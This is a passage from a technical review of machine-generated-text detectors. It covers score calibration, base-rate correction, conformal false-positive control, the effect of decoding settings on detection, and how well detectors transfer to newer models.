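Isotonic regression can fit a curve of any shape that never falls as the score rises. Where the proportion of machine-written texts drops at higher scores, it merges neighbouring scores. In the table from Huang and colleagues, 86% of familiar texts that scored around 0.71 were machine-written, but only 60% of those that scored around 0.89 were. Isotonic regression would give both groups the same value, between 60% and 86%. Because it is so flexible, it needs more labelled texts than the other methods to avoid fitting chance variation.

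All three conversions give texts with the same original score the same probability. Suppose that among texts scoring 0.9, 95% of news articles but only 40% of recipes are machine-written. A conversion fitted on both kinds of text will return a probability in between, which is wrong for both. The conversions also can't move a human text below a machine text that originally scored lower, so they don't improve the ranking.

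A mistake in converting scores to probabilities can introduce new errors. *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (2025), which scores individual passages in scientific texts, applies temperature scaling because the raw scores are often overconfident or underconfident, depending on the subject and the generator. As printed, its formula divides log q by T, where q is the original score, and then applies 1/(1 + e^−z) to the result. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so no passage could score above 0.5. The standard method uses the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), which is positive when q is above 0.5.

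*Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" to mean correcting the scores of individual tokens before a zero-shot detector combines them into a score for the whole text. The paper reports that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores near the start of a text are unstable. Its "Markov-informed" method gives each token a provisional label, human or machine, then applies a penalty when two neighbours have different labels and a reward when they match. It gives less weight to neighbours near the start. If a single token looks human in a stretch that looks machine-written, its score therefore moves towards those of its neighbours. This correction is meant to separate human and machine texts better by changing their ranking, whereas temperature scaling keeps the ranking and changes only how the scores can be interpreted.

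### Correcting for a different base rate

A detector can be perfectly calibrated on its training mix and still give the wrong probabilities on the web, simply because the base rate there is different. This error has an exact correction. Let L be how many times more common a text is among machine texts than among human ones, and let b₀ be the machine-written share of the training data. For a calibrated detector,

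old odds = L × b₀ / (1 − b₀).

In a collection with base rate b₁, the same text has odds of L × b₁ / (1 − b₁). Dividing one equation by the other removes L:

new odds = old odds × [b₁ / (1 − b₁)] / [b₀ / (1 − b₀)].

Drayson and colleagues don't use this formula, but they publish the numbers needed to apply it. The machine-written share of their training data is 71%, and their threshold is 0.8674. If the scores were calibrated for the training mix, a text exactly at the threshold would have the following probabilities of being machine-written. The share in the last row is close to the one Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web.

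| Base rate | Odds before seeing the text | Odds at the threshold | Probability at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 2.45 | 6.54 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.67 | 0.73 |
| 24% | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

In a web crawl where 24% of pages are machine-written, a page that the detector only just classifies as machine-written would therefore be slightly more likely to be human-written than machine-written.

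The same arithmetic suggests that the scores were not calibrated to begin with. The validation texts were about half human and half machine, so a calibrated detector's best threshold should be close to the point where both origins are equally likely. At that point the corrected odds are 1, so the original odds are 2.45 and the original score is 0.71. The best threshold was 0.8674, so the surplus of machine text in training explains only part of the upward skew.

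Overconfidence could explain the rest. If the detector's log-odds were about 2.1 times too large, a text that should score 0.71 would score 0.8674. Chance could also explain it. If few validation texts scored between 0.71 and 0.87, any threshold in that range would have worked about equally well. The paper doesn't give the fitted value of T, or say whether the researchers chose the threshold before or after temperature scaling. It lists "calibrated confidence estimates" among its contributions but reports no ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram. The probabilities in the table therefore depend on an unchecked assumption that the scores are calibrated, and the threshold is a reason to doubt it.

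### When the texts themselves change

The correction also assumes that L stays the same. The machine texts in the new collection must resemble those in training, and so must the human texts. A new prompt or an unfamiliar genre can break this assumption even if the base rate is known exactly.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* tested how the wording of a prompt affects how machine-like a text scores. Models from four families wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks, each worded in three ways, from a neutral specification to a request to avoid the typical features of machine writing. The study compared texts by the same model for the same task on four measures of how machine-like they were. The change of wording lowered the scores on three measures and raised them on the fourth, a language model acting as judge. A curator doesn't know which prompt produced a page, so they can't correct for its effect.

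Unfamiliar human writing can make a detector's scores more misleading. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a RoBERTa detector on nine of the ten kinds of text in the MAGE dataset and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this for each kind, testing 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts in total. The detector gave 99.4% of the texts a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but it was right about only 69% of those. It gave 3,019 of the human texts, or 60.4%, a score of at least 0.95.

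There were only 5,000 machine texts, so at most 62% of the texts that scored 0.95 or more can have been machine-written. Such a score therefore multiplies the odds of machine origin by at most 1.7. In a collection where 24% of the texts are machine-written, a text with that score would have at most a 34% probability of being one of them.

On unfamiliar kinds of text, the detector's ranking remained much more reliable than its probabilities, with an average AUROC of 0.934, so someone who looked only at the AUROC could easily miss the problem. The base-rate correction would barely help, because it divides all the odds by the same number. Going from a base rate of 71% to 24% means dividing the odds by about 7.8, which lowers a human text's score only from 0.999 to 0.992.

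Labelled text of the new kind did help. Shen and colleagues adapted a detector to each kind of text with ten human and ten machine examples, then combined it with the original detector. At a false-positive rate of 1%, average sensitivity rose from 58.8% to 69.0%. To use this method, a web curator would need such examples for every kind of page.

### Controlling false positives without probabilities

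A curator who can't get reliable probabilities can still limit the false-positive rate. Conformal prediction does this using only a set of human texts, known as the calibration set. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies it to detectors, and Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, use a version that gives each new text a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration texts that score at least as high) / (m + 1),

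where m is the size of the calibration set. Suppose there are 999 human texts and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 5/1,000 = 0.005, and a curator with a target of 1% would flag the text because p is below 0.01.

The method works for any detector, however badly calibrated, because it uses only the order of the scores. If the new text is human and exchangeable with the calibration texts, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not affect the statistics, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of ranking in the top 1% is at most 1%. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set may give a rate above 1%. In a simulation by Janga and Zhan with 1,000 human passages and a target of 1%, the actual rate for 200-token passages was usually between 0.5% and 1.7%.

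A p-value of 0.005 means that at most about 0.5% of human texts would look this machine-like, not that the text has a 0.5% chance of being human. To calculate that chance, a curator also needs the base rate of machine text and the share of machine texts that score as high.

Exchangeability fails if the calibration texts differ from the new ones, and a difference in length can be enough. Many zero-shot scores are averages over tokens, and averages over fewer tokens vary more. Janga and Zhan show that if a threshold gives a false-positive rate of α at n₀ tokens, and the average human score doesn't depend on length, the rate at n tokens is

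1 − Φ( z √(n / n₀) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate at 200 tokens would have a rate of 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

With real detectors, the false-positive rate on shorter passages can rise above or fall below the target. When the researchers set thresholds on 200-token passages to give a 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29.4% of 10-token human passages. A detector based on average log-probability flagged only 1.0%, because its typical score for human text falls as passages get shorter. When they set a separate threshold for each length, the average false-positive rate over 300 random splits of the data stayed between 4.9% and 5.1% for all three detectors they tested, at every length from 10 to 200 tokens.

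Controlling false positives does not make a detector more sensitive. With its length-specific thresholds, Binoculars caught 59% of machine passages at 200 tokens but only 11% at 10. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule for when to abstain, or return no verdict. For each length, they estimate sensitivity on machine texts of known origin. If the upper confidence limit of that estimate is below a chosen minimum, the system reports insufficient evidence at that length. This decision depends on length, not on the score, so the limit on false positives still holds for the remaining texts. With a minimum sensitivity of 80%, the system abstained for every detector at every length. With a minimum of 50%, it gave verdicts only for Binoculars at 200 tokens, the longest passages in the study.

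They also derive the number of tokens a detector needs to reach a given sensitivity:

n = (1/ρ) × [ (z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀) ]².

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average token scores for human and machine text, σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations, and ρ is below 1 when neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the target false-positive rate and sensitivity. Halving the difference between the average human and machine scores quadruples the text length required. For the log-probability detector, the estimated length is about 1,100 tokens for 80% sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate.

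Abstaining on a page still leaves the curator to decide whether to include it in the training data, so the curator needs a separate rule for pages whose origin is unclear.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

At 50 tokens, Janga and Zhan's threshold for the log-probability detector had a false-positive rate of about 5% overall, but 13.2% on Wikipedia passages and 0.8% on news. The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, using human texts from that group.

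Resetting the threshold can raise sensitivity too. Huang and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs by recent commercial models. Using its own labels, Pangram detected 36% of them from the papers' LaTeX source, the code that typesets the formulas. The researchers then reset the threshold so that 0.1% of human passages from the same kind of paper would score above it, and detection rose to 88%. On text extracted from PDFs, it rose from 32% to 66%. Pangram's scores already separated most of the proofs from human writing, but its standard cutoff was far too high for them.

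Group-specific thresholds require a lot of human text. *NormDetect* uses one threshold for all eight sections of a simulated website, then checks each section separately. A detector passes if the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate is at most 1% in every section. Binoculars (with a step that cleans up disguised characters) and a fine-tuned DeBERTa each wrongly flagged seven of 7,521 human documents. Binoculars passed, but DeBERTa failed because its errors were more concentrated. RADAR failed with only two false positives, both of which must have been in the smallest section (521 documents).

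Those two errors show how little a small sample can establish. To demonstrate a false-positive rate of at most 1% at this level of confidence, a curator must test at least 299 human documents from the group and find no false positives. For a rate of at most 0.1%, the number is nearly 3,000.

The curator also has to know which group a document belongs to. A page's length is easy to measure, and its web address often shows what kind of site it comes from. But the curator usually can't tell whether the author was writing in a second language, and so can't set a separate threshold for those writers, even if the detector flags them more often.

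## How do decoding settings change what detectors miss?

Developers usually train a detector, or set its threshold, on text that a model generated with a few decoding settings. With a different setting, the same model can produce text that the detector misses or even ranks as more human than human writing.

### What each setting does to the probabilities

Let p(v) be the probability that a language model gives to token v at the current position. A decoding setting replaces p with a new distribution q, and the program draws the next token from q. Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

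q(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T).

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and as T approaches 0 the model always picks the most likely token. Temperatures slightly above 1 can make text much worse because a vocabulary contains so many improbable tokens. Suppose that one token has a probability of 99% and 100,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. A temperature of 1.2 raises their combined share to 13%, or about one token in eight, while a temperature of 0.7 cuts it to 0.001%. Low temperatures therefore produce text that is too predictable and often repeats itself, while high ones produce text full of words that don't belong.

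Top-k and nucleus sampling cut off part of the distribution. Both use

q(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u in S} p(u) for tokens in a set S, and q(v) = 0 for all others.

Top-k and nucleus sampling both choose from only the most probable tokens. Top-k always keeps k tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps more when the probability is spread over many tokens. Both methods produce too many common words and too few rare ones. The excess of common words is usually larger with top-k, because it keeps the same small number of tokens even where hundreds would fit.

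The repetition penalty works on the raw scores z(v) that the model computes before it has any probabilities. For each token that has already appeared in the text, the program divides a positive raw score by a penalty θ (and multiplies a negative one by θ). It then computes

q(v) = exp(z′(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z′(u)),

where z′ is the score after the penalty. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 20 and the best alternative has 17, which makes "the" 20 times as likely. If "the" has appeared before, a penalty of 1.05 cuts that advantage to about 8 times, and a penalty of 1.2 makes the alternative the more likely choice. Ordinary prose repeats words like "the" in almost every sentence, so the penalty pushes the program towards words that few people would choose there.

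Dubois and colleagues write the penalty differently, as p(v)^(1/θ) for repeated tokens. With θ above 1, this formula would make repetition more likely, but they generated their texts with the standard Hugging Face software, which applies the penalty to raw scores.

### Settings that fool people

Developers introduced truncation to make text read better. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) tested whether truncation also made text harder for classifiers to detect. They used GPT-2 to generate 250,000 training passages under each of three decoding settings, and fine-tuned a separate BERT classifier (an encoder similar to RoBERTa) to tell each set from web text. University students, who first worked through ten examples as a group, judged passages from the same three settings. The table gives accuracy on passages of 192 tokens,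 where guessing would score 50%.

| Setting | Classifier | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| Untruncated sampling | 79% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students and the easiest for the classifier. People notice nonsense, and truncation removes most of the improbable words that cause it. The classifier can use the surplus of common words that people overlook. The 500 most common first tokens covered about 80% of the top-k passages, but it took at least 1,100 to cover the same share of human text or of text from either of the other two settings.

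*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 11 generators and 12 detectors, with thresholds set to flag 5% of human texts. Detectors caught far more text generated with greedy decoding than with random sampling. A repetition penalty of 1.2, which no earlier comparison had included, lowered the share they caught by up to 38 percentage points.

Among the news articles in RAID, Binoculars detected all of those GPT-4 wrote with greedy decoding, but only 0.1% of those Mistral wrote with random sampling and a repetition penalty. The two groups differ in both model and decoding settings, so this comparison can't show how much the settings contributed.

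### When the ranking reverses

Dubois and colleagues took 2,000 human texts and their prompts from RAID and had a single generator, Llama-3.2-3B, write 37 counterparts to each text. One counterpart came from plain sampling, and the other 36 from six decoding rules at six values each. They then ran Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with the generator and its instruction-tuned version as the scoring models, which is close to the best case for both methods.

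The table shows selected results. The diversity column gives the average number of consecutive words before the share of distinct words falls below 72%. Human texts had a perplexity of 14.3 and a diversity of 95.

| Setting | Perplexity | Diversity | AUROC, Binoculars | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 28 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 70 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
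| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 685 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 15,265 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 5.0 | 51 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 73.7 | 103 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 10.4 | 70 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 428 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Repetition penalty 1.2 | 547 | 4,374 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

An AUROC of 0.02 means that Binoculars gives the human text the more machine-like score in 98% of random pairs of human and machine text, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores still separate the two kinds of text, since reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.98. The error is in the decision rule, which treats surprising text as human, even though text generated at a temperature of 1.1 is much more surprising than human writing.

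Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold so that Binoculars also flags texts with extremely high scores. That rule would also flag some human text, perhaps pages full of rare names or scanning errors. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, a curator would have to split that 1% between the two thresholds, so the detector would catch less ordinary machine text. A second threshold would do little for Fast-DetectGPT on text generated with a repetition penalty of 1.05, because the human and machine scores overlap almost completely.

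The reversal also makes averages misleading. The AUROC for a mixture of machine texts is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by each setting's share of the text. For an even mix of temperatures 0.5 and 1.1, Binoculars would have an AUROC of about 0.51, which is close to chance, although it separates each half from human text almost perfectly.

To find out why detectors fail, the researchers compared AUROC across settings with several measures of the text. Entropy, which measures how uncertain the scoring model is about the next token, had the strongest correlation, at −0.91 for Binoculars. Perplexity had a correlation of only −0.46, and they conclude that it is not the best predictor. But this is a linear correlation, distorted by a few settings with perplexities in the thousands. When they compared rank orders instead, the correlation was −0.94 for perplexity and −0.98 for entropy.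 It made almost no difference how far a setting moved the probabilities from the model's own. Strong truncation changes them a great deal, but it makes the text more predictable, and both detectors detect predictable text.

The highest temperatures matter less in practice than the table suggests. At a temperature of 1.2, Llama's abstract for a paper on image segmentation became fragments of code and unrelated words, which few people would publish. The abstract with a repetition penalty of 1.05 is more worrying. It reads like a clumsy but real abstract, apart from a few invented words such as "constraintigraph", and at this setting Binoculars ranks most machine texts as more human than the human ones.

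Detectors show a similar weakness with a much stronger generator. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5 write scientific abstracts under different temperatures, nucleus values and frequency penalties (OpenAI's counterpart to the repetition penalty). Existing zero-shot detectors became noticeably worse as the frequency penalty rose. Two versions of the researchers' own method stayed fairly steady and, averaged across settings, beat the corresponding versions of Lastde, a recent competitor, by 7.5 and 11.6 AUROC points.

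Their method scores only the least probable tokens and adds a measure of entropy at those positions. If a different setting leads to a token that is a tenth as probable, the log-probability falls by 2.3, however low it already was. The entropy barely changes, because it depends on the whole distribution and a rare token makes up very little of it. This may explain the steadiness, but another of their tests suggests that entropy contributes little. On Reddit posts, removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.9 points, while scoring all tokens instead of the least probable ones lowered it by 6.7. They didn't repeat that test with different penalties.

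### Training on several settings

A supervised detector can learn to flag text that is too surprising as well as text that is too predictable, because it has no built-in rule that machine text must be predictable. It only learns this if its training data contains machine text that is too surprising. Dubois and colleagues trained each of their RoBERTa classifiers on text from one decoding setting and tested it on text from all the others. The table gives average accuracy for groups of settings, with training settings in rows and test settings in columns.

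| Trained on | Temperature below 1 | Top-k | Plain sampling | Repetition penalty | Temperature above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | 95% | 91% | 79% | 68% | 63% |
| Top-k | 95% | 95% | 89% | 76% | 68% |
| Plain sampling | 88% | 92% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Repetition penalty | 57% | 60% | 70% | 96% | 98% |
| Temperature above 1 | 52% | 54% | 61% | 88% | 95% |
| Mixture of all 37 | 96% | 95% | 95% | 98% | 98% |

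Low temperatures and truncation make text more predictable, while penalties and high temperatures make it less predictable. A detector trained on text from one group of settings does badly on text from the other, and the worst result, 52%, is barely better than guessing. Plain sampling falls between the two groups and is the best single setting to train on.

Ippolito and colleagues also found that a middle setting transferred best, but theirs was nucleus sampling. Their detector for untruncated text scored 48% on top-k text, compared with 92% for the corresponding detector here. The two studies used different generators, classifiers and passage lengths, any of which could explain the gap. A developer can't assume that plain sampling will always be enough.

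Training on the mixture of 37 settings gives at least 95% accuracy on every setting. It loses little accuracy because evidence accumulates over a passage. If each setting supplies an equal share of the machine texts, an ideal detector for the mixture gives a text from any one setting at least 1/37 of the odds of being machine-generated that an ideal detector for that setting alone would give. If each token multiplied the odds by 1.05, about 74 tokens would make up the factor of 37, and these passages averaged more than 350 tokens.

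The mixture in the older study was less successful, scoring 89% on top-k text, 74% on nucleus text and 72% on untruncated text. The last two scores are seven and ten points below those of the specialist detectors.

The calculation provides no guarantee for settings outside the mixture. When Dubois and colleagues trained a detector only on text from settings whose diversity resembled that of human text, its accuracy still averaged 94% but fell to 80% at a temperature of 1.3. The full mixture also covers only one generator and one set of human sources, and accuracy fell when the researchers used human news articles from other sources. Mixing settings did little for the zero-shot detectors. Replacing Binoculars' main scoring model with an average over all 37 settings raised its AUROC at a temperature of 1.1 only from 0.02 to 0.03.

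### The words that truncation removes

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, approach truncation from the human side. They take human texts and count how many of the writers' words a language model could not have produced under a given setting. For a text of n tokens, the exclusion rate is

R = (number of positions where the writer's token is outside S) / n,

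where S is the set of tokens that the setting allows at that position. They computed it for five open models on fiction, news and Wikipedia articles.

| Setting | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Nucleus, 0.95 | 3.9% |

At 8%, a passage of 250 tokens contains about 20 that the model could not have chosen. Most human tokens are easy to predict, with a median rank of 1 or 2 in the model's list, but the mean rank is between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally choose tokens much further down. The excluded tokens are mainly in content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate analysis with three GPT-2 models, a limit of k = 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, compared with 12% in function words such as "the" and "of". Truncated text therefore already lacks some of the rare material that model collapse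 erodes.

These exclusions can occur even when the model predicts human writing accurately. Across the settings, the share of human tokens excluded is close to the share of probability that each setting discards. The model gives rare words, as a group, a probability that roughly matches how often people use them, and truncation then sets that probability to zero.

If truncation leaves a regular trace, a simple detector should find it. The researchers generated 1.86 million texts with six open models under 59 decoding settings and described each text by two numbers: its average log-probability under a reference model and the variety of its two- to four-word phrases. Three standard classifiers using these numbers reached mean AUROCs of 0.968 to 0.974. Beam search was the easiest to detect, at 0.997, and top-k sampling the hardest, at 0.948. Raising the nucleus sampling threshold from 0.6 to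 0.95 lowered the AUROC from 0.978 to 0.935.

Those averages come from favourable conditions. The researchers trained a separate classifier for every combination of model, subject area and setting, and tested each one only on the setting it was trained on. Continuations of the same prompt could also appear in both the training and the test data. The mean AUROC was 0.925 when classifiers were trained on all the settings together and tested on new prompts, and 0.929 when the generator was missing from the training data. Individual results went as low as 0.53. The main experiment also left the software's default settings on alongside the named ones, so some texts were generated with heavier truncation than their labels indicate.

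Generator size affected detection less consistently than decoding settings did. AUROC fell significantly with size within the GPT-2 family but not within Qwen2, Mamba or RWKV, and the estimate for all families together was a small decline. A classifier trained only on text from GPT-2 XL (2019) reached a mean AUROC of 0.949 on five newer models, compared with 0.950 for classifiers trained on those models. The newer models have at most 11 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not extend to today's largest systems.

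Garcés Arias and colleagues then tested whether a gentler cutoff would make text harder to detect. Probability-floor sampling keeps every token whose probability exceeds a minimum ε, which may be only a few tokens where the model is confident but can be hundreds where many words would fit. With ε = 0.0003, the rule excluded 4.2% of human tokens, compared with 8.8% for nucleus sampling at 0.9, although both allowed about 90 tokens on average. A variant called η-sampling, which lowers the floor further where the model is very unsure, excluded 5.3%.

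They generated new texts from 5,261 prompts with two models. For Qwen2-7B, as predicted, the settings that excluded fewer human tokens led to a lower AUROC, and the lowest floor reduced it by 0.14 to 0.16 compared with nucleus sampling. The results for GPT-2 XL were mixed. The same floor raised the AUROC by 0.01 with one classifier and lowered it by 0.11 with another, and a higher floor raised it by about 0.08 with both.

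Truncation therefore only partly explains why detectors work. It accounts for text that is too predictable, but not for the untruncated texts in Dubois and colleagues' experiment that were easy to detect because they were too unpredictable. The experiment does support the idea that a gentler cutoff makes text harder to detect, since Binoculars' AUROC was 0.77 on text from the most permissive η-sampling setting and 0.97 with nucleus sampling at 0.9.

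Text that is hard to detect isn't necessarily good. Garcés Arias and colleagues analysed 300 human ratings and found a correlation of 0.10 between a text's quality and its estimated probability of being machine-written, too small to distinguish from chance. A curator who removes pages with high detector scores therefore can't assume that this removes the worst machine text.

### Scores when the mix is unknown

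Changing the decoding setting can ruin a detector's calibration even if nothing else about the collection changes. Ippolito and colleagues measured the average probability of machine authorship that each of their detectors gave to test sets that were about half machine-written. A calibrated detector would average about 50% on each set.

| Trained on | Average score, top-k test | Average score, nucleus test | Average score, untruncated test |
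|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 60.9% | 27.9% | 14.5% |
| Nucleus | 49.2% | 51.7% | 48.9% |
| Untruncated | 7.3% | 22.6% | 38.3% |

The detector trained on untruncated text gave the top-k test set an average score of 7.3%. The expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the true share of machine-generated texts, so here it was at least 0.43. The nucleus detector's averages are about right, but it could still be poorly calibrated, because scores that are too high for some texts can offset scores that are too low for others.

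Correcting for the base rate would not help, because machine text made up half of both the training and the test data. The error comes from the machine texts themselves. If setting j produces a share wⱼ of the machine texts in a collection, the odds that a text with score s is machine-written are

[b / (1 − b)] × [Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(s)] / h(s),

where b is the base rate, fⱼ(s) is how often machine texts from setting j get that score, and h(s) is how often human texts do. Calibration on one collection fixes the weights wⱼ at that collection's values.

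Suppose a detector gives scores below 0.1 to 90% of human texts, 5% of machine texts generated with decoding setting A, and 80% of those generated with setting B. In a collection that is half machine-written, a text scoring below 0.1 has a 5% chance of being machine-written if all the machine texts come from A, and a 47% chance if they all come from B. A curator who calibrated the detector on A would keep these texts as almost certainly human in either case.

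*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) derives bounds on a detector's false-positive and false-negative rates, and both bounds loosen as the texts in use differ more from those in calibration. A new decoding setting, however, changes only the machine texts. With a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate stays the same and all the harm is in the false negatives, which checks on human text would not reveal. A curator who sets a threshold on known human pages, as *NormDetect* and *IdeaLens* do, could find the expected number of false positives while the detector missed most of the machine text.

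To estimate a detector's sensitivity, a curator needs machine text generated with the settings people use, but web pages don't record those settings. Researchers can choose any setting for open models, but commercial services restrict the choice. Garcés Arias and colleagues had to accept the providers' defaults for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and Dugan and colleagues could apply the repetition penalty only to open models. Training a detector on data from more sources doesn't fully solve the problem either, as Shen and colleagues found when they pooled several benchmarks and tested on one they had left out.

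A curator can generate test pages under many settings and report the detector's sensitivity for each. For any mix of those settings, the overall sensitivity lies between the lowest and highest of these figures. A detector that catches 95% of text from one setting and 20% from another could catch anywhere from 20% to 95% of the machine text in a crawl, depending on the mix.

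## Are larger and newer models harder to detect?

In 2019, text from larger language models was harder to detect than text from smaller ones. In more recent studies, detection depends much less on a model's size than on whether the model has been trained as a chatbot and whether the detector was trained on that model's text.

### Size in the GPT-2 family

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, partly to allow time for research on misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported how well several detectors recognised text from each size. The simplest was a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. Its accuracies, shown below, come from Clark, Radford and Wu's notes accompanying the code. Guessing would score 50%.

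| Parameters | Untruncated sampling | Top-k, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

With untruncated sampling, accuracy was 14 points lower for the largest model than for the smallest, but only 4 points lower with top-k sampling. Clark and colleagues found that top-k text has too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. The decoding setting causes this imbalance, which may be why a larger model reduces it so little.

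Solaiman and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning RoBERTa on GPT-2 text, which detected the largest model's output with about 95% accuracy. They also trained detectors on text from each model size and tested them on the others. Detectors trained on a larger model worked well on smaller ones, but did worse when trained on a smaller model and tested on a larger one. A likely reason is that detectors trained on small models learn to rely on conspicuous mistakes that larger models no longer make. The researchers concluded that detection would become harder as models grew.

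Later results don't show a steady decline in detectability. Garcés Arias and colleagues found a significant effect of size within the GPT-2 family but not within three others. Detectability didn't follow size or age among the six open models in their main experiment, where Llama 3.1 was the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.993, and Falcon 2 the hardest, at 0.945.

*When Detection Fails* (2025) had four models write social media posts on given topics, then tested a detector under ideal conditions, with training data that matched the test data. The detector's accuracy was 99.0% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 99.2% for one with 8 billion, 99.7% for GPT-4o mini and 99.9% for GPT-4o. Larger models were, if anything, slightly easier to detect in this test.

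### Base models and chat models

GPT-2 was a base model, meaning OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers of modern chatbots add post-training, which trains the model to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. Post-training doesn't change the number of parameters, so researchers can separate its effect from that of size by comparing the same model before and after.

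*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* makes this comparison for several pairs of models. Both models in each pair continued the same human-written openings of news articles, scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces and college essays. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original.

| Detector | Base-model text flagged | Post-trained text flagged |
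|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

In the studies above, model size never had an effect close to this large. The researchers had removed broken or repetitive base-model text and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help choose among the rest, which may have made the base models look more human than they usually do. But post-training also moved the models further from ordinary human prose by another measure. The researchers searched a large collection of web text from before 2023 for word sequences that also appeared in the continuations. In all five kinds of writing, human continuations had the longest matches, followed by base-model text and then post-trained text.

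Detectors can still recognise base-model text if they are trained on it. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained one detector on text from eight variants of a model, including the base version, instruction-tuned versions and reasoning models. Accuracy was lowest on the base version, at 97.33%. The test was small, with 600 texts, and used the same variants for training and testing. The result suggests that the commercial detectors miss base-model text largely because they have learned to recognise chatbot text.

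### Models released after the detector

If detectors depend on familiar text, they may work less well on text from models released after their last update. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested this with 23 model versions that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version condensed each of 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT into key points, then expanded those points into a new abstract. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors on different sets of these rewrites and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

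A detector trained on the version it was judging caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites, so newer versions were not inherently hard to detect. A detector trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. It caught less than 85% for GPT-5 and for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta and the newest in the study.

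| Version under test | Rewrites caught after training on earlier versions only |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |

Detectors trained on newer models could also fail on older ones. Those trained on three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, whereas the GPT-2 detectors transferred well from larger models to smaller ones. But a detector trained on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a model from a different company.

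Vocabulary explains much of this pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each version used each word and compared pairs of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical word frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common. Across 253 pairs, the divergence had a rank correlation of −0.85 with detection, so a detector trained on one version tended to do worse on another the more their vocabularies differed. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. A curator could therefore generate sample texts with a new model and compare their vocabulary with that of earlier versions before deciding whether to retrain a detector.

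Adding every new model to the training data does not fully solve the problem. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. It had seen only about 140 of them, because the researchers used one rewrite per paper. When trained on all the available rewrites, the detector still missed 37.9%. Running 23 separate detectors and flagging any text that at least one flagged caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. With stricter thresholds that brought false positives back to about 1%, the 23 detectors missed one Muse-Glimmer rewrite in six.

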